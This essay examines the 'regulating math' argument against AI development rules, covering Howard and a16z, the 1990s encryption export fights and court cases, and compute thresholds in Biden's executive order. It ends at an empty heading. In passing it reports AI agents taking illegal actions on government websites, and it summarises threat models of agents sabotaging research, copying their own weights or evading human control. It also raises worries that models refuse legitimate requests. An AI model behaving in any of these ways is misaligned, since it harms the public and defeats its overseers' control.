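# The "regulating math" argument against rules on how AI models are built

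## What the argument says and what it is aimed at

Supporters of the "regulating math" argument hold that the law should leave the building of AI models alone and govern only what people do with them. A model is a very long list of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. If that is all a model is, the supporters say, then a law about how companies build models is a law about mathematics. Software developers and venture capitalists gave the argument its best-known wording in 2023 and 2024, after researchers had proposed government safety standards for the most capable models. They have since made the argument to state legislatures and Congress.

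Most of the dispute is about whether use rules for AI are enough or development rules are needed too. A development rule is a legal duty or limit on training, testing, securing or releasing a model, whatever anyone later does with it. An example is a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before selling access to it. A use rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, such as committing fraud or screening job applicants. The development rules in question mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. People who favor these rules generally want use rules as well.

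### From training to use

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, is one of the argument's main advocates. His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) explains how a model is trained. Training starts with a list of random numbers called weights. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, converted into numbers. The program multiplies and adds these numbers and the weights to produce an output, compares it with the word that came next in the text, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output would have been closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the finished list begins 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, and the code that runs it is under 300 lines long.

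The developer then trains the model further on narrower material, a step called fine-tuning, which turns a model that predicts missing words into one that answers questions and declines some of them. Fine-tuning takes little computing, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the answers from their version described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute.

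Around this point the developer tests what the model can do and adds safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Staff often start using it for the company's own work. Howard distinguishes two ways the model can then reach outsiders. In a deployment, the company runs a system built on the weights and lets customers query it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In a release, the company gives outsiders the weights themselves. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model.

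| Stage | What happens | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer computes the weights | Development rules, such as a duty to write a safety plan or guard the weights against theft |
| Testing | The developer measures capabilities and adds safeguards | Development rules, such as mandatory tests or outside audits |
| Internal use | Staff run the model on the company's own work | Contested |
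| Deployment or release | The developer sells access or publishes the weights | Development rules, such as disclosure duties or conditions on release |
| Use | Customers, businesses and criminals put the system to work | Use rules, such as the law of fraud, civil rights and consumer protection |

Internal use is hard to classify because most product regulation is written as if such use does not matter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the assumptions that AI law has inherited from product markets: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. None of these assumptions holds when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research.

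### Three versions of the slogan

People who object to "regulating math" may mean any of three things, and the objections need different answers.

Taken literally, the slogan means that a model is only mathematics, so a government cannot sensibly regulate it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has come closest to saying this outright. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, quotes two of Andreessen's posts. In one he wrote, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". In an earlier one he called regulation of "AI (math)" the foundation of a new totalitarianism.

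The legal version of the argument is that code and weights are speech, so the First Amendment would cover them in the United States. It goes back to the fights over encryption exports in the 1990s. If courts accept it, it limits rules on development, even useful ones. It could also limit some rules on use, since its proponents tend to regard a model's outputs as protected speech too.

The policy version is that harm happens when people use models, that existing law already covers most of that harm, and that rules on development therefore add burdens but little protection. It does not depend on any claim about the nature of mathematics or the reach of the Constitution. Legislators mostly hear this version, and it is the only one that evidence about the effects of laws can settle.

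Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered the literal version of the argument at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. According to Hays's report, he asked, "Isn't your brain just math?" and said that by the same reasoning nobody need fear Hitler, since "The whole universe is math." The reply is flippant, but it works, because if a mathematical description put a thing beyond regulation, nothing could be regulated. It doesn't show that any particular rule on training is good, and Amodei conceded that the models of the day were not autonomous enough to pose much serious risk.

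Howard uses the mathematics more carefully than Andreessen does, and Amodei's joke does not answer his argument. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard wrote that models are "nothing but mathematical functions" that take in numbers and return numbers. He argued that because they do nothing until someone connects them to a system that can act, "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". A model stored on a disk is indeed inert, but that doesn't establish his conclusion, because inert things can still call for precautions. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before deployment.

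Howard's second mathematical point is sound and has practical consequences. Anyone who receives a model's weights can change them, so no developer can guarantee that a released model will never do harm. In *Politicians can't change math*, Howard (2024) used this point against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. He compared the bill to making microwave manufacturers swear that their ovens would stay harmless after strangers had rebuilt a quarter of them. This is a good objection to a law that demands a guarantee, but a much weaker one to a duty to run tests, publish the results or guard the weights, because a developer can do all of these whatever happens to the model later.

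Training rules, as legislators have usually drafted them, apply to a few large industrial projects with data centers, payrolls and suppliers, not to people writing equations. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and five to ten firms in the United States produce them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, calculates that the training compute behind the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024.

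Howard also argued that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a large model, and that a government determined to stop them would have to police what people do on their own machines. The worry is reasonable if a rule is meant to stop everyone from training a capable model. But a rule that covers only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, the illustrative trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan, would not apply to the volunteers. Such a rule might also miss something dangerous, depending on how cheaply others can match the most advanced models.

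### The policy version as four claims

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, gives the fullest short statement of the policy version. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) writes that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made". Someone who commits murder with a hammer is held responsible, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". Similarly, he says, Congress promoted the early internet without placing burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol networked computers use to exchange data. He argues that when lawmakers sort models by "the math that is used to create them" and burden developers with duties, they regulate the science of AI without benefiting consumers.

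a16z has money at stake. It has invested billions of dollars in scores of AI companies, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI among them, as Hays reports. The firm presents its interest as a long one: its funds run for 10 to 20 years, and a market built on unsafe products would collapse before they paid out, as a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* puts it. Anthropic is no more disinterested. It backed the California bill, and on a16z's theory established companies gain from rules that keep newcomers out. So the backers' motives are poor evidence either way, and it is better to break the argument into claims that can turn out false.

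The argument rests on the claim that harm occurs at the point of use. Howard (2024) wrote in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that an AI model is "a general purpose piece of software", "much like a word processor, calculator, or web browser", and that its creator cannot rule out misuse any more than the makers of those tools can. A single serious harm from a model that no outsider had used would count against the claim about the point of use, at least in its simple form. Howard has since refined that claim. If a developer connects a model to outside systems during training, Howard counts this as a deployment that "can potentially cause harm" and that the law may regulate, and sees no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently. This is a large concession, because it means that one of the argument's leading advocates would accept legal duties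 on a company that has sold and released nothing, provided that the duties apply to running the system and not to computing the weights.

The next claim is that rules on use, existing or new, cover the harm. Perault lists the laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, antitrust, fraud and civil rights, none of which makes an exception for AI, and asks for more money and technical training for prosecutors. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews is an example of a new use rule. It targets the reviews rather than the makers of the models that may have written them, and *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praises it for that reason. The claim is still current. In the a16z podcast episode *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed why existing laws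 may already address many of the risks people attribute to AI.

The effectiveness of such laws depends on enforcement, as a16z acknowledges, and on there being a person to enforce them against. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, the New York University academics Dhar and Sedoc (2026) also want the law to concentrate on use, because they think nobody can get hard guarantees from the technology. But their opening example fits poorly with Perault's picture of a criminal using a tool. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken illegal actions that exploited flaws in government websites.

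Another claim is that development rules slow innovation. Howard predicted that researchers would avoid promising lines of work for fear of triggering the California bill, and that some would leave the state. Any test of this claim has to compare development rules with the use rules that would replace them, since use rules cost money too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use rules may well cost more, because they apply to far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans and similar goods. As worded, it might have required an employer to write both documents just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not usually favor regulation, and Ball joined the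 White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the paper, so their doubts about use rules deserve some weight.

The last claim is that regulation entrenches established firms, because the fixed cost of compliance takes a larger share of revenue from the new or small firms competing with them. A compliance program costing $1 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 million, and 0.01% at one with sales of $10 billion. Large companies can assign "dozens of lawyers and engineers" to the task, in Perault's words, and startups can't. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) adds that incumbents seek out regulatory capture, which it describes as "a wall of laws and regulations" that startups cannot climb.

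The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to firms that the rule covers. A high enough threshold exempts every startup, and Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend one partly for that reason. With such a threshold, the entrenchment claim depends on an indirect effect, which Howard describes better than a16z does. Small firms build on models that large firms give away. If the law makes releasing those models for free too risky, small firms that the rule exempts will still end up paying their largest competitors for access.

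a16z's later proposals are a good deal less absolute than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses. It goes on to suggest that a federal office test models for national-security capabilities, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and the ability to evade human control. It also suggests that Congress consider making developers of all but the less powerful base models disclose who built the model, when they released it and what its intended uses are. A disclosure duty of that kind is a development rule, if a light one. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* even assigns the federal government responsibility for laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. Part of the firm's complaint is evidently about which government makes the rules.

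Others make a milder version of the argument. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (American Enterprise Institute, December 2026), Howell argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing frontier risks, and that frontier developers cannot manage risk alone. Most supporters of development rules could agree with both points.

### Hammers, protocols, medicines and aircraft

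Perault's comparisons imply that the law has historically regulated what people do with technology and not how it is designed. As a generalization, this is wrong. Pharmaceutical companies must show that a medicine is sufficiently safe before they sell it, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft manufacturers must meet design standards, airlines must maintain the planes, and pilots must fly them competently. *From Turing to Tomorrow* gives both examples in reply to the demand to "regulate uses", and describes rules at several stages of a product's life as the default in many fields. Even the design of a hammer can have legal consequences after someone is injured, because in some jurisdictions, as a16z itself explains, a manufacturer is liable for a defective design if a safer one was economically feasible.

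It seems to matter who can find the danger and who can do something about it. Anyone can see what a hammer might do, and its maker could not prevent an assault without spoiling the tool. A patient cannot detect a drug's toxicity by looking at the pill. Frontier models are closer to the drug in this respect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that developers can test a model's capabilities, change its training data and teach it to refuse harmful requests, while users can do little or none of this. a16z concedes that developers are better placed than users to make such changes, but objects that the changes would be too broad, because a provider that wanted to bring misuse close to zero would have to refuse whole categories of legitimate questions. TCP/IP is a weaker comparison than the hammer because its designers specified what the protocol does, whereas a frontier developer has to discover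 much of what a model can do by testing it.

The comparison with medicines has its own weaknesses. Regulators can judge a drug against its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has none, which is Howard's point about word processors. Drug development also changes little from year to year, and a pill already on the shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, where an internal process failure can make a safe product risky overnight, so they would place duties on the company instead of on each model. Those duties would still be development rules. The analogies show that the law routinely regulates design, which refutes the appeal to history, but they don't establish whether a legislature should regulate the design of AI models.

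### The opposing case

Defenders of frontier-model rules rest their case on three claims, any of which, if true, would leave a gap that use rules cannot fill.

They say that some harm happens before release. METR describes three routes: thieves steal the weights, employees misuse a model that the public does not know exists, or an AI agent pursues goals that nobody intended, perhaps sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Howard's willingness to regulate internal deployment would address much of the last two, but not theft, because a duty to guard the weights has to apply before anyone runs the model. Some lawmakers have already accepted that harm can come before release. California, New York and the EU have frameworks that call on frontier developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI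 Model Use* (2026).

They also say that some users cannot be deterred. A use rule works mainly through the threat of punishment, which deters a company with assets and a reputation much more than a foreign intelligence service or an attacker whom no investigator will identify. a16z grants that AI lets people with little technical skill attack critical infrastructure, and expects more groups to try, but denies that this adds any net risk because defenders also gain from AI. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between computer networks and disease. Howard prefers to protect the physical points that an attack would have to pass through, such as machines that print DNA. He admits that securing all of them would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

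The remaining claim is that some releases cannot be undone. A company can shut off access to a model it runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. A few hours of fine-tuning on a modest computer can then remove any safeguards it built in. Howard stresses these facts as much as supporters of regulation do. The supporters conclude that the decision to release is the last point at which a developer or a government can prevent misuse of the model. Howard concludes that a society must choose between assurance that models will not cause harm and models that people outside the big technology companies are free to hold and change.

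## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The phrase "regulating math" owes much of its force to a 1990s dispute over encryption exports. At the time, the United States required a license to send strong encryption software abroad. The government defended the requirement for most of the decade and then largely dropped it. Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure (the algorithm) and a secret number (the key). An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, so the strength of a well-designed system depends on the key's length in bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each further bit doubles the eavesdropper's work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

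### How the controls worked

US law put encryption products on the Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of military goods, and a company needed the department's approval to sell them abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study for Congress, reports that officials could take as long as they needed to decide and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and that no court could review the decision.

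From 1992, mass-market software could move to lighter export rules at the Commerce Department if it used one of two approved algorithms with 40-bit keys. To let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, the software could also use a public-key system with numbers of up to 512 bits. Public-key systems need longer keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is easier than trying every value. The 40-bit keys gave weak protection, and by 2004 an ordinary home computer could try all of them in under two weeks.

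Americans remained free to write, sell and use encryption of any strength at home. The controls restricted only its release abroad, whatever the recipient meant to do with it. According to the National Research Council, they were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence commercial products. The aim was delay because senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to foreign messages in the long run. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that few companies wanted to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions, so the Clinton administration could use export rules to shape what Americans bought.

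The government also counted posting encryption software on the internet as exporting it, which exposed Phil Zimmermann to investigation. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their e-mail and files. Copies reached foreign users, although the program had been uploaded only to sites in the United States. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, a think tank's 2015 history written in defense of strong encryption, recounts that the Justice Department investigated him for three years over possible export violations. Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging him.

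Alongside the export controls, the White House proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key, giving the government a backdoor, or deliberate means of access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The chip was never widely adopted, but the administration still wanted keys to be held outside users' control, and it offered companies looser export rules if they arranged for approved third parties to hold them.

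### Source code as speech

The licensing rules produced some odd results. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook and a disk of the source code printed in it. The department allowed free export of the book but classed the disk as a controlled item.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions. A hash function turns an input into an output of fixed size, and some uses require that nobody can work out the input from the output. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. He wrote one, called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the code, an explanation of it in English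 and, at first, his academic paper. He sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that people write source code for other people to read as well as for machines, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The judges had "no doubt" that the First Amendment would apply if the government made mathematicians get a license before publishing equations. They found the export rules unconstitutional because officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules also set no time limit once an application went to the President, and they allowed no appeal to a court.

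The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive ("Much of it surely is not"), and it took no position on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer executes. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who exported it wanted to pass on the tool rather than discuss it.

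The case is weak precedent, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The appeals court agreed to rehear it before a larger panel and withdrew the original opinion in September 1999. The government then changed the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a new decision. Bernstein kept challenging the revised rules and lost in 2003, when the trial judge held that he had no standing to sue, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

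Peter Junger's case produced a lasting ruling. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted fell under the export controls, but that a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code did not. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them. The rules had changed again by then, so the court sent the case back without applying this test to the export controls.

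So neither case exempted code from regulation. Together they give the "regulating math" argument serious support against requiring licenses to publish, but rather little support otherwise.

### Why the government gave way

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption over a little more than three years. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control, and companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for key recovery, a later name for arrangements that let the authorities obtain keys. In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring these plans. Enthusiasts had by then built a machine for $250,000 that could break 56-bit encryption, so the concession was modest. A year later the White House announced that it would end nearly all limits on retail products, whatever their key length.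 The rules of January 2000 made this change and also allowed the export of publicly available source code, but kept restrictions on sanctioned countries and some government buyers.

The administration was under pressure from several sides to loosen the controls. In a 1996 study, Tech Monitor reported, the National Research Council advised the government to make 56-bit encryption easily exportable and warned that foreign competitors would otherwise fill the gap. A bill to lift most of the controls eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority. Software companies wanted the foreign sales. The Ninth Circuit's ruling, four months before the White House announcement, presumably helped, but the administration had begun loosening the rules well before the ruling.

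### What the controls did

The National Research Council concluded from the state of the market in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption for a time. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the rules clearly limited what they sold abroad, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs. But the council noted that few people used encryption in the United States either, so indifference explained some of the delay, and that the major powers made their own codes, which American export rules could not affect.

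Foreign substitutes existed early but took time to weaken the controls. A security company's survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The council read the brochures for some of the foreign ones and found many unsound designs, including a British program that accepted a one-character key, though it did not think comparable American products were better on average. By June 1999, New America reports, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products, with quality comparable to that of American ones. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the key-escrow policy, puts the weakening earlier, describing the controls as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s. Both judgments can be right, because a determined person could get strong encryption early in the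 decade, but most people used whatever came with their software.

Nobody knows how much the controls cost American companies. The council's estimates of the affected market ran from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. The market was hard to measure partly because encryption was only one of many features in a product such as Lotus Notes, which customers bought in order to work together. If a foreign customer rejected such a product over weak encryption, an analyst could count the whole price as lost or only a small part of it. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. New America treats this projection as clear evidence of harm, but that seems to put too much weight on a forecast about such a poorly measured market.

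There is better evidence that the rules weakened products in the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with up to 128-bit encryption, but limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the weak version because downloading it was more convenient. The National Research Council found that the licensing process was hardest on small companies. Large companies had lawyers who knew the system, while start-ups were more likely to leave encryption out. This supports the entrenchment claim, at least for a licensing system with vague criteria and no exemption for small firms.

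Some software still supported weak export-grade keys long after the law that had called for them ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could intercept a connection forced a vulnerable browser to accept a 512-bit export-grade key. The attacker could crack the key within hours and read passwords and other private data. Logjam, disclosed two months later, also forced connections down to export-grade keys. New America calls both flaws a direct result of the split between domestic and export versions. Engineers had also left the obsolete option in place for 15 years after they could have removed it, but without the controls there would have been much less reason to create it.

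The larger claim, that lifting the controls launched the internet economy, is doubtful. New America says the victory for strong encryption helped jump-start online business, and names eBay, PayPal and Amazon. Bernstein, who had every reason to think the controls harmful, points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that Amazon dates from 1994 and that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. The controls made software worse and probably prevented some sales, but a new industry still developed while they were in force.

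### Casado's lesson for AI

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, lists "attempting to regulate math" and "adding backdoors to phones or cryptography" among policies that "have failed in every attempt to employ them". He expects such approaches to fail with AI too unless there is a material change in "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy. He wants lawmakers to depart from existing computer regulation only where there is such a risk.

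Casado gives no example of regulating math, but the export controls are the obvious one. "Failed in every attempt" is too strong a description of them, since they were meant to gain time and did gain some, though the harm they did looked worse every year. He also praises "extending lawful intercept to compute systems" as a policy that worked. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps. That is a rule about how companies build a technology, so the history he draws on does not divide neatly into good rules on use and bad rules on design.

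Backdoors and export-grade keys weakened products that honest people relied on, and attackers could exploit the weakness as well as governments could. Most proposed rules on AI development would not do this. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, or protecting its weights from theft, does not make the model less secure for customers. The comparison is fairer for rules that would lead models to refuse harmless requests, which a16z worries about.

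The history of encryption controls does apply to how AI knowledge and files spread. The National Research Council observed that algorithms can cross borders "inside the heads of people" and that anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost. Published training methods and released model weights can spread in the same ways. Foreign suppliers are also ready to provide what American rules restrict. An American rule on release would not have kept Qwen 2, the Chinese model in Howard's example, off the internet.

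Training a frontier model takes scarce chips and a very large budget as well as published research, whereas Snuffle's four pages, a hash function and an ordinary computer were enough for a working encryption system. The National Research Council drew much the same line in the 1990s, when it wrote that governments could control encryption hardware about as well as traditional munitions but that software was much harder to control. Casado himself says that export restrictions on computer chips have had "limited but likely positive outcomes", which is awkward for the "regulating math" slogan because frontier training depends on chips. Even so, not every rule on training would necessarily work. The need for chips and money helps a regulator only while a given capability remains expensive to reproduce, and it helps very little once the weights are public.

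### Weights, training and outputs under the First Amendment

Both encryption rulings protected source code because people use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning covers research papers and human-written training code well, and the short program that runs Llama 3 70B is source code in the judges' sense. The weights look more like the object code that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on, because nobody wrote them and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study them, and both appeals courts rejected the argument that code loses protection because it has a practical function.

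Training an AI model is further from speech than publishing encryption code is, since a company running calculations in a data center is not yet communicating with anyone. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the export rules with a law requiring building permits. Publishers cannot challenge a permit law on its face as censorship, even though an official might someday use it to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant. A general rule on large training runs seems closer to a permit law than to the export rules.

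Courts have begun to consider whether AI output is protected speech, but have given no clear answer so far. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Scholars had disagreed on the question before the ruling. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly for the sake of its readers, while Peter Salib has argued that such output is nobody's protected speech.

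On this reasoning, the AI rules most open to challenge are bans on publishing research or code, and licenses to publish that officials can refuse at will. A legislature can fix much of what was wrong with the export licenses by writing definite criteria, short deadlines and court review into the law. An outright ban on publication is harder to defend, because the Ninth Circuit noted that the national-security exception requires proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Bans on releasing weights are less certain to fail, because a court would first have to decide whether weights are expression. If it held that they are and followed the Sixth Circuit, the government would need evidence of real harm, such as test results showing what a particular model can do.

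Disclosure rules raise a separate problem, compelled speech. Courts are more willing to let the government make a company disclose plain commercial facts than its opinions on contested subjects. Rules that require a company to test a model or secure its weights are probably the safest legally, since they govern what the company does and leave it free to publish what it likes.

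## Compute thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act of 2024 each set a compute threshold, a number of mathematical operations used in training above which a legal duty applies. The threshold determines which developers must report to the government or take precautions, much as a company's headcount determines which employment laws it must follow. Because they count mathematical operations, these rules fit the phrase "regulating math" literally if any AI rules do, but neither forbids a calculation.

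### Biden's reporting duty

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to. It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because fine-tuning can remove them.

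A developer cannot apply this definition before training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. So the order also set interim conditions that a developer could check in advance. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Secretary was to replace these figures with better technical conditions and update them regularly. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations a second in one data center had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

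A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the weights, and how it protected both against theft. It also had to share the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Until official testing guidance existed, the company had to share the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. It did not have to pass a test or wait for permission to train or release a model.

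The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies for national defense. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reports, but it had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting requirement ended too soon for anyone to tell whether such reports improve safety or slow development.

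### What the thresholds cost to reach

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. Each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token, two when the program computes its output and four when it works out how to adjust the weights. Llama 3 70B, the Meta model described earlier, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below both the American threshold and the EU's main one, which is 10^25. Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

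Estimating the cost of 10^26 operations requires an assumption about the chips used. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers usually used. In a large training run it might reach 40% of that rate, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million.

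| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Biden's order, for biological models | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Biden's order, for other models | 69 million | $140 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. They leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments, so a company that trains such a model spends much more. They also depend on the chip used, and every cost in the table would halve if a newer chip did twice as much work for the same rent.

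The strength of the entrenchment claim depends on the threshold. The main American threshold spared almost every small firm, since a company that can spend $140 million on one training run is not the garage start-up of a16z's *Little Tech Agenda*. But a start-up with a good funding round could spend the $14 million needed to reach the EU threshold, and a university laboratory could spend the $140,000 needed to reach the American threshold for biological models. The biological threshold was set low because a specialized model might be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one, but it shows that a compute threshold doesn't automatically exempt small developers.

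### Andreessen's "classified" story

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, objected to the order in much stronger terms than its text seems to support. According to Fortune (2024), they complained that it would regulate who could operate the most powerful supercomputers, and Andreessen warned that it would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies. The order required owners of the largest clusters to report them but did not stop anyone from owning one. The companies that had to report were mostly the large ones Andreessen expected the order to favor.

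In their best-known charge, Andreessen and Horowitz said they had warned Biden administration officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than by its applications, might eventually mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. By their account, which they called "verbatim", the officials replied that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", that the research vanished, and that the government could do it again. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024 and reports that they played a key role in Andreessen's decision to endorse Trump.

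The wording changed in later tellings. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, the official's reply was conditional: the government would do it "if we need to do that for math or A.I. going forward". The two versions have the same gist, but a conditional statement is less alarming than a boast, and at most one version can be verbatim. No transcript of the meeting is public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's AI meetings (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*), but he was not an official, so his denial doesn't settle what the official said.

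Even if an official did say it, the comparison with physics is a poor guide to what the administration was doing. Congress had to pass a law to make nuclear weapons research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor, information about weapons design is secret from the moment someone produces it. Universities still went on teaching nuclear physics, and journals went on publishing it, outside the areas closest to weapons. Executive Order 14110 classified no AI research and restricted no publication. An attempt to license the publication of AI mathematics would also meet the First Amendment problem that the Ninth Circuit identified in the encryption rules. Andreessen had good reason to be disturbed if an official talked this way, but the remark is evidence of that official's attitude and very weak evidence about reporting duties.

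### The European rules

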